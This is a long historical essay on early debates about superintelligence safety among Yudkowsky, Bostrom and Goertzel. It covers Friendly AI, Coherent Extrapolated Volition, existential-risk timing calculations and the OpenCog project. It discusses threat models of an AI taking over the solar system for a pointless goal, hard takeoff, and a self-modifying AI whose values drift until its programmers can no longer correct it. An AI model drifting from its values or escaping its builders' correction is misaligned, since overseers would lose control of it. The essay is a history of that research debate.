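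A reader objected that clever people can have different values, as oil executives do when they risk other people's lives, or can work for institutions that pressure them to continue. Hibbard had made much the same objection in 2003, and Yudkowsky's single data point is not enough to refute it. His claim is also hard to test, because he could always conclude that a researcher who understood his arguments and kept building, as Goertzel did, was not clever enough to succeed.

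### What he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky warned readers not to rely too much on his memory. He wrote that he could not stand to read his old work, that people who had been there had already corrected him once, and that he was unsure of the order of events and even of the years. One commenter on *My Naturalistic Awakening* thought the change had mostly happened about a year earlier, and remembered intense relief when *Creating Friendly AI* came out. The institute published that book in June 2001, so the commenter may have been thinking of when Yudkowsky first accepted that an AI needed to be made friendly.

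His messages from the first half of 2002 support the later date. In April Yudkowsky told people who wanted to make a difference to ignore everything except existential risks. In May he advised them to devote whatever resources they set aside for altruism to the singularity. In June he complained in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity* (2002) that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil only wanted to predict the singularity and did not understand the idea of influencing it. He also told Leitl that month that a slowdown would let the wrong people win the race. By then he cared a great deal about how the singularity turned out, but his strategy was still to reach it first.

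His memory seems less reliable about what he believed in 2001. In 2008 he wrote that he had not known then whether a superintelligence could turn everything within its reach into paperclips. Yet *Creating Friendly AI* described a "Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe", in which an AI turns the solar system into computing material to solve a problem in mathematics. So he could already picture a machine with a pointless goal and enormous power. In 2002 he added the conclusion that his own original plan would have produced such a machine.

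In a message dated 9 December 2002, Yudkowsky wrote that he would like to see organisations working on human intelligence enhancement. He offered them his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year and deal with the legal problems with the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. But he said the institute worked on AI because humanity was not paying enough attention to support such projects and "Moore's Law goes on ticking." A reader quoted the message in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* and asked whether Yudkowsky had written it before or after his realisation.

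In *Intelligence enhancement* (2001), Yudkowsky told a correspondent that getting from DNA to greater intelligence was not necessarily easier than getting from ones and zeros to AI. By December 2002 he was friendlier to enhancement, but he still chose AI, partly because computers were getting faster, which was one of his old reasons for hurrying. Either his realisation came in the last three weeks of 2002, or it did not immediately change his view of the alternatives. He came round to enhancement much later. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online material for his book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presents it as a realistic hope. It suggests that people a step or two beyond Einstein might learn to notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they would not.

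Signs of a change are clearer after that. In May 2003 Yudkowsky admitted to Hibbard that he could not write guidelines that would make an AI project safe. On 2 October he posted *HUMOR* (Yudkowsky 2003) to SL4. It gives a joke table of Friendly AI failures for a role-playing game, in which players roll three ten-sided dice to find out what has gone wrong. One AI grants every spoken request literally, another counts animals, plants and complex machines as voters, and a third obeys any majority of the United Nations General Assembly. In 1999 Yudkowsky had expected a seed AI to sort out its own ethics, but he was now listing ways in which a nearly correct one could go wrong.

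After changing his mind, Yudkowsky was no longer ready to write code. In 2001 he had been waiting for money, but now he wanted to understand the problem first. He found this hard to admit, because AI researchers respected people who had a program, or at least said they could write one if somebody paid them. He complained that the field had no place for someone who intended to build an AGI, did not know how, and was trying to find out. Goertzel replied that many academics did theoretical research on AI. Yudkowsky answered that those academics no longer expected their research to end with them building an AGI.

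He urged individual researchers to take the danger seriously, but he did not campaign for everyone to stop. In 2008 he still thought his old arguments about the harm of government regulation were more or less correct, though he had lost much of his faith in science and private industry and had more sympathy for critics of technology. He publicly called for a total halt to AI development only in 2023, in a *Time* magazine article described in the encyclopedia entry *Eliezer Yudkowsky*.

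### What people would want if they knew more

He also still meant to build a superintelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he proposed that the first one should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and then act on the wishes they would share.

A person who asks for the glass on the left, not knowing it contains poison, would ask for the other glass if they knew. The AI would "extrapolate" in this way from what people want now to what they would want after learning and reflecting, and look for "coherence", or agreement, among the results. The proposal depends on the hope that many disagreements come from ignorance, lack of time or flaws people would like to lose. Nesov described the procedure as a way to answer the single question of what humanity wants to do next. If the answer was that people found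 the whole idea of advanced AI horrible, the AI would shut itself down.

This kept part of Yudkowsky's old plan, since he still wanted a machine to find moral answers that people could not find for themselves. In the 1990s he had expected it to discover a truth that would bind every mind, but now he wanted it to work out something about human beings. An optimisation process can pursue such a target, but only if the programmers specify it correctly, and nobody knew how to do that.

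Yudkowsky tried to keep his own opinions out of the goal he set for a Friendly AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he wrote that he imagined a good superintelligence setting up a world with better rules and then fading into the background, but that he was barred from programming this into one. In the 2004 paper, he asked how an American of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. He thought interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists in 1800. He expected that something about the future would horrify people now too, and said he did not plan to trust any procedure blindly.

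Other commenters doubted that people's wishes would agree. One pointed out that some people do not want a superintelligence, and that removing the effects of culture would remove much of what people value. The same commenter asked how the machine would decide who counted as human once people could gradually turn themselves into machines. Yudkowsky had asked Bostrom a similar question in 1998.

### A change of sign

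Yudkowsky had been sure in 1997 that a superintelligence would be good, but in 2008 he was sure that his 1997 design would have killed everyone. A reader named Cormac asked how much such large mistakes had reduced Yudkowsky's confidence in his current views, and added that Yudkowsky still wrote as if he had never admitted a failure.

Yudkowsky replied that "confidence is cheap" and so is doubt, because anyone can write in either style. He asked readers to look at what he did instead. His failures had raised his standard for relying on an idea about AI. Because of them, he had so far held off writing code, had spent years on theory, and had recently prepared for the possibility that somebody else would have to take over his work.

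This is a good answer as far as his own project is concerned. A person who suspects that a field contains landmines does not need to be sure before deciding to stay out of it, and Yudkowsky had given up status in order to stay out. But the race makes the decision harder. Suppose he still thought there was some chance that his old confidence had been justified, so that *s* was really 0.8 now and would be 0.9 in two years. Otherwise *s* is 0.01 now and would be 0.10, as in the calculation above, and *r* is 0.01 in both cases. If he gives his old confidence an even chance of being right, the results are:

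- Start now: 0.5 × 0.405 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.2075
- Wait two years: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.157

Starting now is again the better choice. With these figures, waiting is better only if he is at least 83% sure that his old confidence was wrong. Someone who was merely uncertain would have kept building, so Yudkowsky needed to be quite confident that he had been wrong before he would stop.

He would have objected to giving the old estimate any such weight. He complained of researchers who did not know whether their designs could work and who asked him, "How can you be so sure I won't win the lottery?" He thought that very few of the possible designs were safe, and that a person who did not know how to find one had no grounds for claiming an even chance of success, or a one-in-six chance. This reasoning is reasonable for a design that nobody can explain, but less convincing as a judgement on all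 his rivals, because he had not seen every design they might produce and had been wrong before about what a superintelligence would do.

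## Nick Bostrom weighs delay against extinction

Bostrom never held the belief that Yudkowsky had to give up before he came to fear superintelligence. In December 1998 Bostrom told the Extropians that it was right to wait a year if doing so would greatly raise the odds of survival, and he kept to this rule in the philosophy papers he published over the next five years. The rule does not settle how fast to go, because waiting might also lower the odds. In one 2003 paper he argued that a small gain in safety is worth millions of years of delay, and in another he recommended building superintelligence as soon as possible.

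### Disasters with no second attempt

In April 2001 Bostrom gave a talk on human extinction at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation. He then announced a "beefed-up" written version, in *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, and asked for comments. Hanson and Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's first funder, sent some, and Bostrom also discussed the subject with Bill Joy.

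The result was Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A car theft is personal and endurable, genocide is local but terminal for the people it destroys, and existential risks are both global and terminal. He defined them as risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential." People have learned to manage fires, epidemics and car accidents by trial and error, but that method cannot work against a disaster that leaves no one to learn from it.

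Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes. The last three refer to "posthumanity", a future in which people or their successors have abilities far beyond those of present humans.

- Bangs: intelligent life goes extinct fairly suddenly, by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches: human life continues but can never reach posthumanity.
- Shrieks: posthumanity arrives, but in a form that realises very little of what was possible and desirable.
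- Whimpers: a posthuman civilisation gradually and irreversibly loses the things people value.

Under this definition, a world that gives up advanced technology forever has suffered a crunch. Bostrom wrote that without technology the chance of avoiding an existential disaster would be nil. He was cautious about how people reached the posthuman future but never doubted that they should try.

*Endgame Philosophy*, an essay in the book *Calamity Theory*, complains that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high", so that violence on a planetary scale can fall into a lesser category. Bostrom did say that a risk humanity could survive might still be horrible and unacceptable. But he wanted people to put existential risks first, so a risk's category affects its priority.

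Bostrom ranked his list of bangs roughly by probability and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, below the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the possibility that humanity lives in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example, a machine that uses up the solar system to solve a mathematical problem, was much the same as one in *Creating Friendly AI*. He also included superintelligence among the shrieks. A flawed machine could take over and pursue the wrong goals, or a small group could use a properly working one to impose its own values on everyone.

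Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total probability of an existential disaster below 25%, though he called this a subjective opinion. He proposed a rule of thumb, "Maxipok", which was to maximise the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential disaster. He contrasted it with the more familiar rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He joked that under the familiar rule everyone should start partying, because no action can rule out extinction completely and so the worst case is always extinction.

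### Choosing the order of inventions

Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently ban a technology with large commercial potential. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but a single breach could be fatal if the banned product is a self-copying machine that eats the biosphere. He thought people had more influence over how fast technologies develop, and perhaps over the order in which they arrive. He therefore recommended "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines should come before engineered viruses, and defences against self-copying machines should come before the machines are widely available.

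Bostrom supported strong measures to enforce the right order of development. If a laboratory developed a general-purpose nanotechnological assembler before anyone had a defence, he wanted an international coalition to restrict its use temporarily and monitor compliance. The coalition should first put pressure on countries that refused to join, and use force if nothing else worked. Yudkowsky's *Singularitarian Principles* had opposed even regulating nanotechnology.

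Bostrom counted superintelligence among the technologies that should be developed faster. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the period between the first dangerous nanotechnology and an adequate defence. He thought nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. His main exception was that nanotechnology might have to come first if it was important for the first superintelligence to be an uploaded human, because nanotechnology would make uploading much easier.

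### Ten million years for one percentage point

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from a premise that seems to favour the greatest possible speed. Stars are burning unused, and an advanced civilisation could use their energy to support an enormous number of good lives. Every delay in settling space therefore means that fewer of those lives are ever lived. To estimate how many are lost, Bostrom assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars, that a computer built around each could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and that simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations a second.

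10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

If each life lasts a century, a century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second. Readers who doubt that a computer program can be a person can count only biological humans. With ten billion of them around each star, the loss is still more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

A utilitarian (someone who judges actions by the total well-being they produce) has a strong reason to speed up technology, but a stronger one to prevent extinction. Bringing space settlement forward by even one second would create more lives than any charity could save. Extinction would be far worse than a delay because it would prevent all of those future lives, not just the ones that would have been lived during the delay.

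Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a settled future would last one billion, a ten-million-year delay would lose 1% of it, about the same expected loss as a one-point increase in the risk of losing it all. On the same assumptions, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by about one part in a billion. Any realistic delay to technology would last decades at most, so a utilitarian should care about almost nothing except whether settlement happens.

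The 10²⁹ lives make both losses look enormous but don't affect the comparison between them. Replacing 10²⁹ with ten trillion, or with ten, would leave the exchange rate the same, because it depends only on how long the future is compared with the delay. Later writers mostly kept the conclusion but forgot the starting point. The reference entry *Astronomical waste* notes that writers who use the phrase usually mean the loss from failing to settle space, whereas Bostrom coined it for the loss from delay in settling it.

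The calculation also gives a life in a million years the same weight as a life now. If people value each year 1% less than the year before, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth only a year or two of delay.

Whether delay makes people safer matters even more. Bostrom weighed lost time against a gain in safety, but did not claim that every delay brings such a gain. If people run a 0.1% risk every year of dying out from some other cause while they wait for a safer superintelligence, ten years of waiting cancels a safety gain of one percentage point, and the acceptable delay shrinks from ten million years to a decade or two. If slowing down also lets less careful builders finish first, even one year may be too long. Yudkowsky could therefore have accepted all of *Astronomical Waste* in 2003 and still told Leitl that a slowdown was a mistake. The two already agreed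 that avoiding extinction mattered most, and were arguing about how to avoid it.

### People who are alive now

Bostrom's conclusion changes for anyone who does not count possible people. On a "person-affecting" view, people have duties to those who exist or will exist anyway, and failing to create someone harms nobody. Extinction is then bad only for its victims. If none of them could have lived to see space settled, Bostrom wrote, six billion people would lose an average of perhaps 40 years each. He considered this a very important problem, comparable to poverty, hunger and disease, but not one that outweighed everything else.

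But some people now alive might benefit if a singularity or a cure for ageing came soon enough, and Bostrom thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%. A person who might live for billions of years would lose as much by dying of old age before the cure arrives as by dying in an extinction. Someone with a person-affecting view therefore has to weigh the two risks and put more emphasis on speed, whereas a utilitarian who counts everyone should always choose safety.

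Bostrom gave no exchange rate for this case, but the death rate at the time provides a rough one. About 150,000 people died every day, or nearly 1% of the world's population each year. A one-year delay would therefore add about as much to a typical person's chance of dying as one extra percentage point of extinction risk. By this standard, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about a year of delay, instead of ten million years.

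Bostrom had noticed the problem in *Existential Risks*. If a good future has to include most of the people now alive, then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, unless life extension or cryonics saved them. He said this "if" raised a profound question about value, which he did not try to answer.

### "With great care, as soon as possible"

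In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom considered whether people should speed up or delay superintelligence. He first warned that programmers might mistakenly build a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, or build one to serve only themselves. They might also create a false utopia, which looks desirable but has irreversibly lost something essential to human flourishing.

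Bostrom agreed with Yudkowsky that the machine's top goal should be friendliness, and cited *Creating Friendly AI*. He also suggested asking a superintelligence how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memories and more intelligence. Yudkowsky built *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* around a similar idea the following year.

Bostrom then returned to his argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology, adding that if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive both technologies. He concluded that the overall risk seemed lowest if people introduced superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible."

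Suppose, to use invented figures, that nanotechnology has a 20% chance of destroying humanity if people face it unaided, and that superintelligence has a 30% chance of doing so no matter when it arrives.

- Superintelligence first: 30%
- Nanotechnology first: 1 − 0.8 × 0.7 = 44%

Superintelligence should clearly come first if its own risk stays the same. But researchers could use the extra years to make it safer. If they cut its risk to 10%, the second total falls to 28%, and waiting is slightly better. "Great care" and "as soon as possible" can therefore conflict, and Bostrom did not say which should take priority.

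This advice was close to the Singularity Institute's policy of 2001, and Bostrom gave much the same reason for it. It also fits *Astronomical Waste*, where he argued that utilitarians should do whatever was safest. In 2003 he thought an early superintelligence was safest, largely because he was so worried about nanotechnology.

According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that people probably should not celebrate advances in computer hardware. He also repeated that a person-affecting view favours speed, since advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die within the century.

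### The 2026 paper

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom finally analyzed the question of timing from the standpoint of people now alive. He wrote it partly in answer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who wanted a global ban on advanced AI. He argued that one could equally say that if nobody builds it, everyone dies, since 170,000 people already die every day. He compared the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether and when to have a dangerous operation, and rejected the comparison with Russian roulette.

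His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. Without it, the average person has 40 years left. With it, he assumed, medicine would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and at the death rate of healthy young adults people would live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the machine kills everyone at once, building it increases life expectancy when

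(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If a successful superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would fall to 33%. Bostrom's result therefore relies heavily on the very long lives. At a risk of 95% the average is 70 years, better than 40, but that average consists of a 5% chance of 1,400 years and a 95% chance of immediate death for everyone. Bostrom acknowledged that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, and he allowed for this in later versions.

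Bostrom then considered delaying the launch while researchers made the machine safer. In one case, the risk starts at 50% and each year of research removes a tenth of what remains. The best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during that year would cancel the gain.

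The table compares that case with two others that use the same rate of safety progress but count all future people, as *Astronomical Waste* did. The figures in the last two rows are illustrations and do not come from Bostrom.

| Whose lives count | Best time to wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 9.4 years | 19% |
| All future people, with a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 38 years | 0.9% |
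| All future people over a billion years, with no other risk | 169 years | about 1 in 100 million |

The second row follows Binder's *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), which weighs the risk of launching against the dangers people face while they wait. Binder was surprised by how easily accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity. He also worried that selfish people would accept even larger risks, so giving them safer methods might not always reduce the danger.

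Bostrom tested how much his answer depended on other assumptions. In the case that gave 9.4 years, valuing future years 3% less each year raises the wait to 11.3 years. Also assuming that life after superintelligence is twice as good lowers it to 6.7, and adding the assumption that extra years matter less to people who already have many raises it to 8.4. If safety research is slow, so that the risk starts at 50% but falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice in the simplest timing model is to launch at once, because more people would die waiting than the research would save. With only the 3% discount added, the best choice in the same case is to wait 29 years.

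He also thought the value of a pause depended on its timing. Before AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterwards they can test the real machine and use it to help with the research, so he expected rapid progress at first and then diminishing returns. He therefore suggested moving quickly until AGI exists and then pausing for a few months or years before using it widely, which he summed up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth." In some versions of the model, it is worth speeding up the first stage to reach those productive months sooner. The plan depends on the builders being willing to stop once they have a machine that could make them rich or powerful. Bostrom admitted that the leading developers were only a few months apart, which would leave little room for one of them to pause alone.

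Bostrom had urged Yudkowsky in 1998 to consider waiting, but now he gave him a long list of ways a pause could go wrong. Research might move underground or to less scrupulous builders. Computers might keep improving, so that AI would advance explosively when the pause ended. Enforcement might lead to a totalitarian government, or a short pause might turn into a permanent ban. Yudkowsky had made several of these arguments to Leitl a quarter of a century earlier.

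The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read *Optimal timing for superintelligence* as a case for speeding up AI, a position he called abhorrent in *Full speed ahead*. A commenter on the forum LessWrong expected people to use the paper to argue for speeding up AI. They would remember the surgery and the harbour, but forget that the calculation left out almost every moral and practical problem. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse the person-affecting view on its own, but that it might be part of a more complicated and plausible view.

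Bostrom had not withdrawn *Astronomical Waste*. He cited it in the new paper as showing that very long delays could in theory be best if they reduced existential risk. He had also said in 2003 that people who valued mainly the living should emphasise speed. He now developed that side of the argument, and his reason for hurrying was mostly disease and old age instead of nanotechnology. He had originally planned to analyse the interests of future generations as well, but in a note to the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he had left this for later work, "which might never get done." That left him without an overall recommendation about timing, because he still had not said how much the living should count against everyone who might come after them.

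## Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute and OpenCog

Ben Goertzel knew the case for Friendly AI well. He wrote an endorsement for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*, debated the subject on SL4 for years, and became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research in 2008. He kept trying to build an AGI throughout. Goertzel accepted that an AGI might wipe out humanity but did not think this was the likely result. He expected people to learn how to make AGIs safe by building simple ones and teaching them.

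### Webmind

Goertzel earned a doctorate in mathematics in 1989 and worked at universities in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. His company, Intelligenesis, later renamed itself Webmind, after its AI program. It had more than 120 employees, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, and ran out of money when the dot-com bubble burst. Goertzel later wrote that the AGI had been almost finished. A commenter on the forum post *Advice for AI makers* joked that Goertzel must have caused the crash, presumably because nobody would be left to discuss it if he had succeeded in building the AGI.

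In the autumn of 2000, a member of SL4 asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI. Goertzel replied on 1 October that he had no big worries about an AI becoming evil for reasons of its own, though he did worry about evil people using one. He argued that AIs on the internet would not grow up among predators and prey. They would succeed by being useful to people, so they would have no built-in urge to attack anyone. His argument did not address the fear of an indifferent AI, such as the machine Bostrom had imagined in 1998, which turns the universe into park benches without any urge to attack anyone.

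Goertzel did not assume that AIs would always be kind. With his reply he sent a passage from a forthcoming book, imagining a society of Webminds, each programmed to be happier when those around it were happy. With no other motive they would soon babble nonsense at one another, so he also wanted to reward them for finding patterns and satisfying users. His team's simulations suggested that compassion then made the whole group more intelligent. But a single selfish Webmind would have an advantage over its compassionate neighbours. Other people would see this and release more selfish ones, and the compassionate society would fall apart. Goertzel thought no authority could control what entered the internet, so the compassionate Webminds would have to refuse to deal with the selfish ones, who would learn to disguise themselves. He still felt that things would turn out well, but he wondered how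 much the intuition of "my little human brain" was worth.

Three weeks later, Yudkowsky told the Extropians that Goertzel had read his plans for a seed AI and seemed to be imagining a Friendly AI that grew more intelligent slowly and took part in the human economy. Yudkowsky hoped to persuade him that a very rapid rise was more likely, or at least that it made sense to design for one. A builder can take precautions against a rapid takeoff without expecting it, but Goertzel never gave the possibility that much weight. During Hibbard's argument with the institute in May 2003, Goertzel wrote that the most important division was between people who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected to approach true AI gradually.

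### A goal that might drift

Goertzel founded his next company, Novamente, in 2001. By September 2008 it had more than 20 staff. *Ben Goertzel* (2008), a short profile, lists the defence contractor Northrop Grumman and the US Centers for Disease Control among its clients. The company was then developing intelligent characters for online games and virtual worlds, but Goertzel also intended its software to become an AGI.

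Yudkowsky asked Goertzel to explain how Novamente's goals worked. Goertzel replied in March 2002 with a rough draft from a book, in *Novamente goal system* (Goertzel, 2002). Novamente held its concepts and goals as nodes in a network, including a goal called MaximizeFriendliness. Yudkowsky wanted a fixed hierarchy with Friendliness at the top. Novamente didn't have one, but Goertzel thought programmers could get much the same effect by keeping the MaximizeFriendliness node constantly active and encouraging the program to treat its other goals as ways of being Friendly.

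Yudkowsky had argued that an AI whose chief goal was Friendliness would modify itself in ways that kept it Friendly. Goertzel doubted this, because one of these modifications might make the AI slightly worse at judging what was Friendly. It would then use its damaged judgement to plan the next modification, and the errors might accumulate. He thought a second goal, never to change its idea of Friendliness, would not help much, because in Novamente the meaning of each concept depended on its links to all the others. The Friendliness node could look the same while its meaning changed.

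He gave no figures, but even very rare errors can matter if there are enough modifications. Suppose each one has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the AI's idea of Friendliness, and the AI never repairs the damage. The chance that the idea survives a million modifications is

0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

Yudkowsky's design let programmers make such repairs, but these help only while the AI can still recognise a correction. Goertzel argued that an early error might damage this ability.

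The best remedy Goertzel could suggest was to have the AI live among friendly humans. People who talk to one another often tend to keep the same concepts, so the AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness. He admitted that this was no guarantee, because people share concepts with others who are about as intelligent as they are and on whom they depend. An AI that had become far more intelligent than its human friends might have little reason to go on learning from them.

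In a May essay on the morality of AIs, Goertzel (2002) gave another reason for expecting Yudkowsky's design to fail. He believed that minds naturally arrange themselves with abstract concepts at the top and concrete ones below, a structure he called a "dual network". Yudkowsky wanted to put something concrete, being good to humans, above everything else. Goertzel predicted that a self-modifying AI would soon rearrange its values into the natural order, and that nobody could say where Friendliness would end up. He preferred to start with abstract values, such as valuing life, even if they were less ideal, because he thought they were more likely to survive. Programmers would build in some and teach the AI the rest through experience.

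Goertzel acknowledged that for an AI that valued life in general, the value of human life might be just one specific rule, on a level with the value of cows. He also asked why an AI as far above humans as humans are above bacteria should value humans in particular, and said the question was not easy. So he accepted less protection for humans in return for values he expected to last. That trade-off is worthwhile only if he was right about dual networks, which he described as his own hypothesis. He wrote that nobody had the science to estimate the chance that Yudkowsky's design would fail. His intuition was that the chance was extremely high, while Yudkowsky's seemed to be that it was fairly low.

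In an SL4 message on the same subject that month, Yudkowsky argued that engineers should not think of a Friendly AI reasoning about morality as "a nonlinear dynamic system". He thought an idealised human doing the same was a better comparison, but that people who understood the design would not need one. His argument did not address the question of drift, because nobody yet had a design they understood that well.

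### Builders who wanted to teach

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur who had taken an earlier company public in Johannesburg, also wanted to build before the theory was complete. He started Adaptive AI in 2001, according to the Singularity Weblog, and wrote an article about the institute's guidelines for Friendly AI. In the SL4 argument over Hibbard's criticisms, one member attributed to Yudkowsky the view that an AI would eventually have to choose its own values, and that nobody should build a mind without first ensuring that it would be competent to do so. The member named Goertzel and Voss as opponents of this view.

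Pei Wang, an AGI researcher who edited a book with Goertzel, thought that nobody could design a safe AI in advance. *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, his exchange with the institute's director, covers whether an AI's character comes from its design or its upbringing. Wang argued that intelligence means adapting to experience, so an AI's friendliness would come mainly from its education. He compared AI designers to parents, who cannot arrange to have only babies who will never become criminals. He also said that most AGI researchers rejected Yudkowsky's approach, and that banning research because of imaginary risks could do as much harm as risky research.

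The comparison with children was popular among people trying to build AGI. The American magazine Reason (2007) reported that Sam Adams, who ran an IBM project to build an AI with the abilities of a three-year-old, thought that growing up was the only route to general intelligence. But children start with more than an ability to learn. Evolution has given nearly all of them a capacity for affection and a wish for approval, and parents work with these. One of Goertzel's later critics pointed out that people cannot train a tiger to care about its handler, however much time they spend with it. Teaching might work on an AI designed to respond to it in the right way, but designing such an AI is the problem that Wang hoped to avoid.

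### The institute pays for OpenCog

In January 2008 the Singularity Institute began paying two programmers to work on an open-source version of Goertzel's AI. Gustavo Gama worked full time and Joel Pitt part time, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. Novamente contributed staff and some of its software, and that summer Google paid eleven students to write code for the project. About thirty people came to an OpenCog workshop in California in October. The project's long-term aim was to speed up the development of beneficial AGI, and it counted tools for AGI safety as part of this work.

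OpenCog let several AI methods share one store of knowledge. The store, AtomSpace, was a network in the computer's memory that combined explicit facts with the weighted connections of a neural network. If it contained the facts that Rex is a dog and that most dogs bark, a method called Probabilistic Logic Networks could add that Rex probably barks, and the other methods could use this conclusion. MOSES, another method, evolved small programs by repeatedly varying them and keeping the best. RelEx prepared English sentences for the system to use, and CogBot connected it to a virtual world. A scheduler, CogServer, ran the methods. Goertzel based OpenCog Prime, his own design for an AGI, on these components.

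OpenCog was an odd project for the institute to support. In October 2000, Atkins, the institute's director, had assured Leitl that the institute was the least of his worries because it had no plans to use evolutionary programming. MOSES evolved small programs inside a larger design rather than a whole mind, but by 2008 Yudkowsky distrusted imprecise designs of any kind.

The decision seems to have come from Tyler Emerson, who ran the institute at the time. Yudkowsky later wrote that Emerson had thought it would be a good idea to fund one of Goertzel's projects, "but that's it." The institute also hoped to become more respectable. In a comment that a reader quoted back to Yudkowsky, someone at the institute complained that critics had wanted it to write code and employ an academic, but were no more impressed after it supported OpenCog and made Goertzel its Director of Research.

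Neither Goertzel nor OpenCog's own history gives the amount. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the institute's tax filings, reports that three people gave it $323,000 between them in 2007, which was most of its income from donations. From 2002 to 2009, the institute spent more than it received only in 2008, when it seems to have used up money left over from 2007. For an organisation this small, one and a half programmers were a substantial commitment.

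People later disagreed about what Goertzel's title, Director of Research, had meant. Yudkowsky objected when somebody called Goertzel a former researcher at the institute, saying that he "never received any salary from us" and had long opposed its ideas. Readers replied that giving him the title was confusing, in that case, and Yudkowsky said he was willing to call it a mistake on Emerson's part. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, Goertzel (2010) wrote that he had taken the title while the institute was helping to fund OpenCog, and had never directed any of the institute's other research. He and the institute had sometimes discussed working together more closely, but nothing came of it.

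These accounts are compatible, since the institute paid Gama and Pitt, and Goertzel did not claim that it had paid him. But the public could not have known how little the title meant, because the Lifeboat Foundation's published biography described him as responsible for directing the institute's research division. A commenter on *Advice for AI makers* asked how the institute could persuade anyone to stop building an AGI while its own research director was helping the AI researcher Hugo de Garis build an AI in China.

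The arrangement gradually ended after Michael Vassar took over from Emerson. The institute decided that OpenCog no longer fitted its focus, and after some delay Goertzel gave up the title of Director of Research, which no longer described his work. He still had it at the institute's conference in October 2009, where he gave a talk on virtual pets and robot children. He had dropped it by October 2010, but the institute's website still listed him under it until a reader noticed the mistake. He remained an adviser and said the separation had been friendly.

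### The "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote his 2010 essay after commenters influenced by the institute had attacked a blog post about his AI project. Several said that creating an AGI without proof that it was Friendly amounted to killing everyone, and hoped OpenCog would fail. One compared creating such an AGI to committing the Holocaust. In the essay, dated 29 October, Goertzel replied to what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race.

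He could not find a clear argument for this claim, so he put one together from what he had heard and read. He thought the conclusion followed if the premises were true.

| Premise | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|
| A mind chosen at random from all possible minds would almost certainly be unfriendly to humans. | Fairly plausible, though great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. |
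| Human values are fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would quickly come to disregard them. | Doubtful. Human values have changed a great deal and already take many forms. |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI is intelligent enough, and humans could do little to stop it. | Possible, but very unlikely before an AGI has plainly reached the level of a highly intelligent human. |
| A hard takeoff would very probably end badly unless it began from a provably Friendly design. | Nobody can estimate this without experimenting on early AGIs. |

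Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. He argued that a proof about a real machine would depend on the laws of physics, which physicists might revise. It would also need an exact definition of safety, but people understand their values mostly through feeling and practice. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that he thought might come close to meeting the institute's standard, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical. He suspected that any AGI able to run on realistic computers would be somewhat unpredictable. Leitl had said much the same in 2002, but had taken it as a reason not to build an AGI.

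Goertzel wanted researchers to build artificial toddlers, game characters, robot butlers and assistants for scientists without waiting for a proof. They would study the intelligence and ethics of these early AGIs and develop a theory from the results. Humanity would then decide whether to create a superhuman AI, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and keep dangerous technologies under control.

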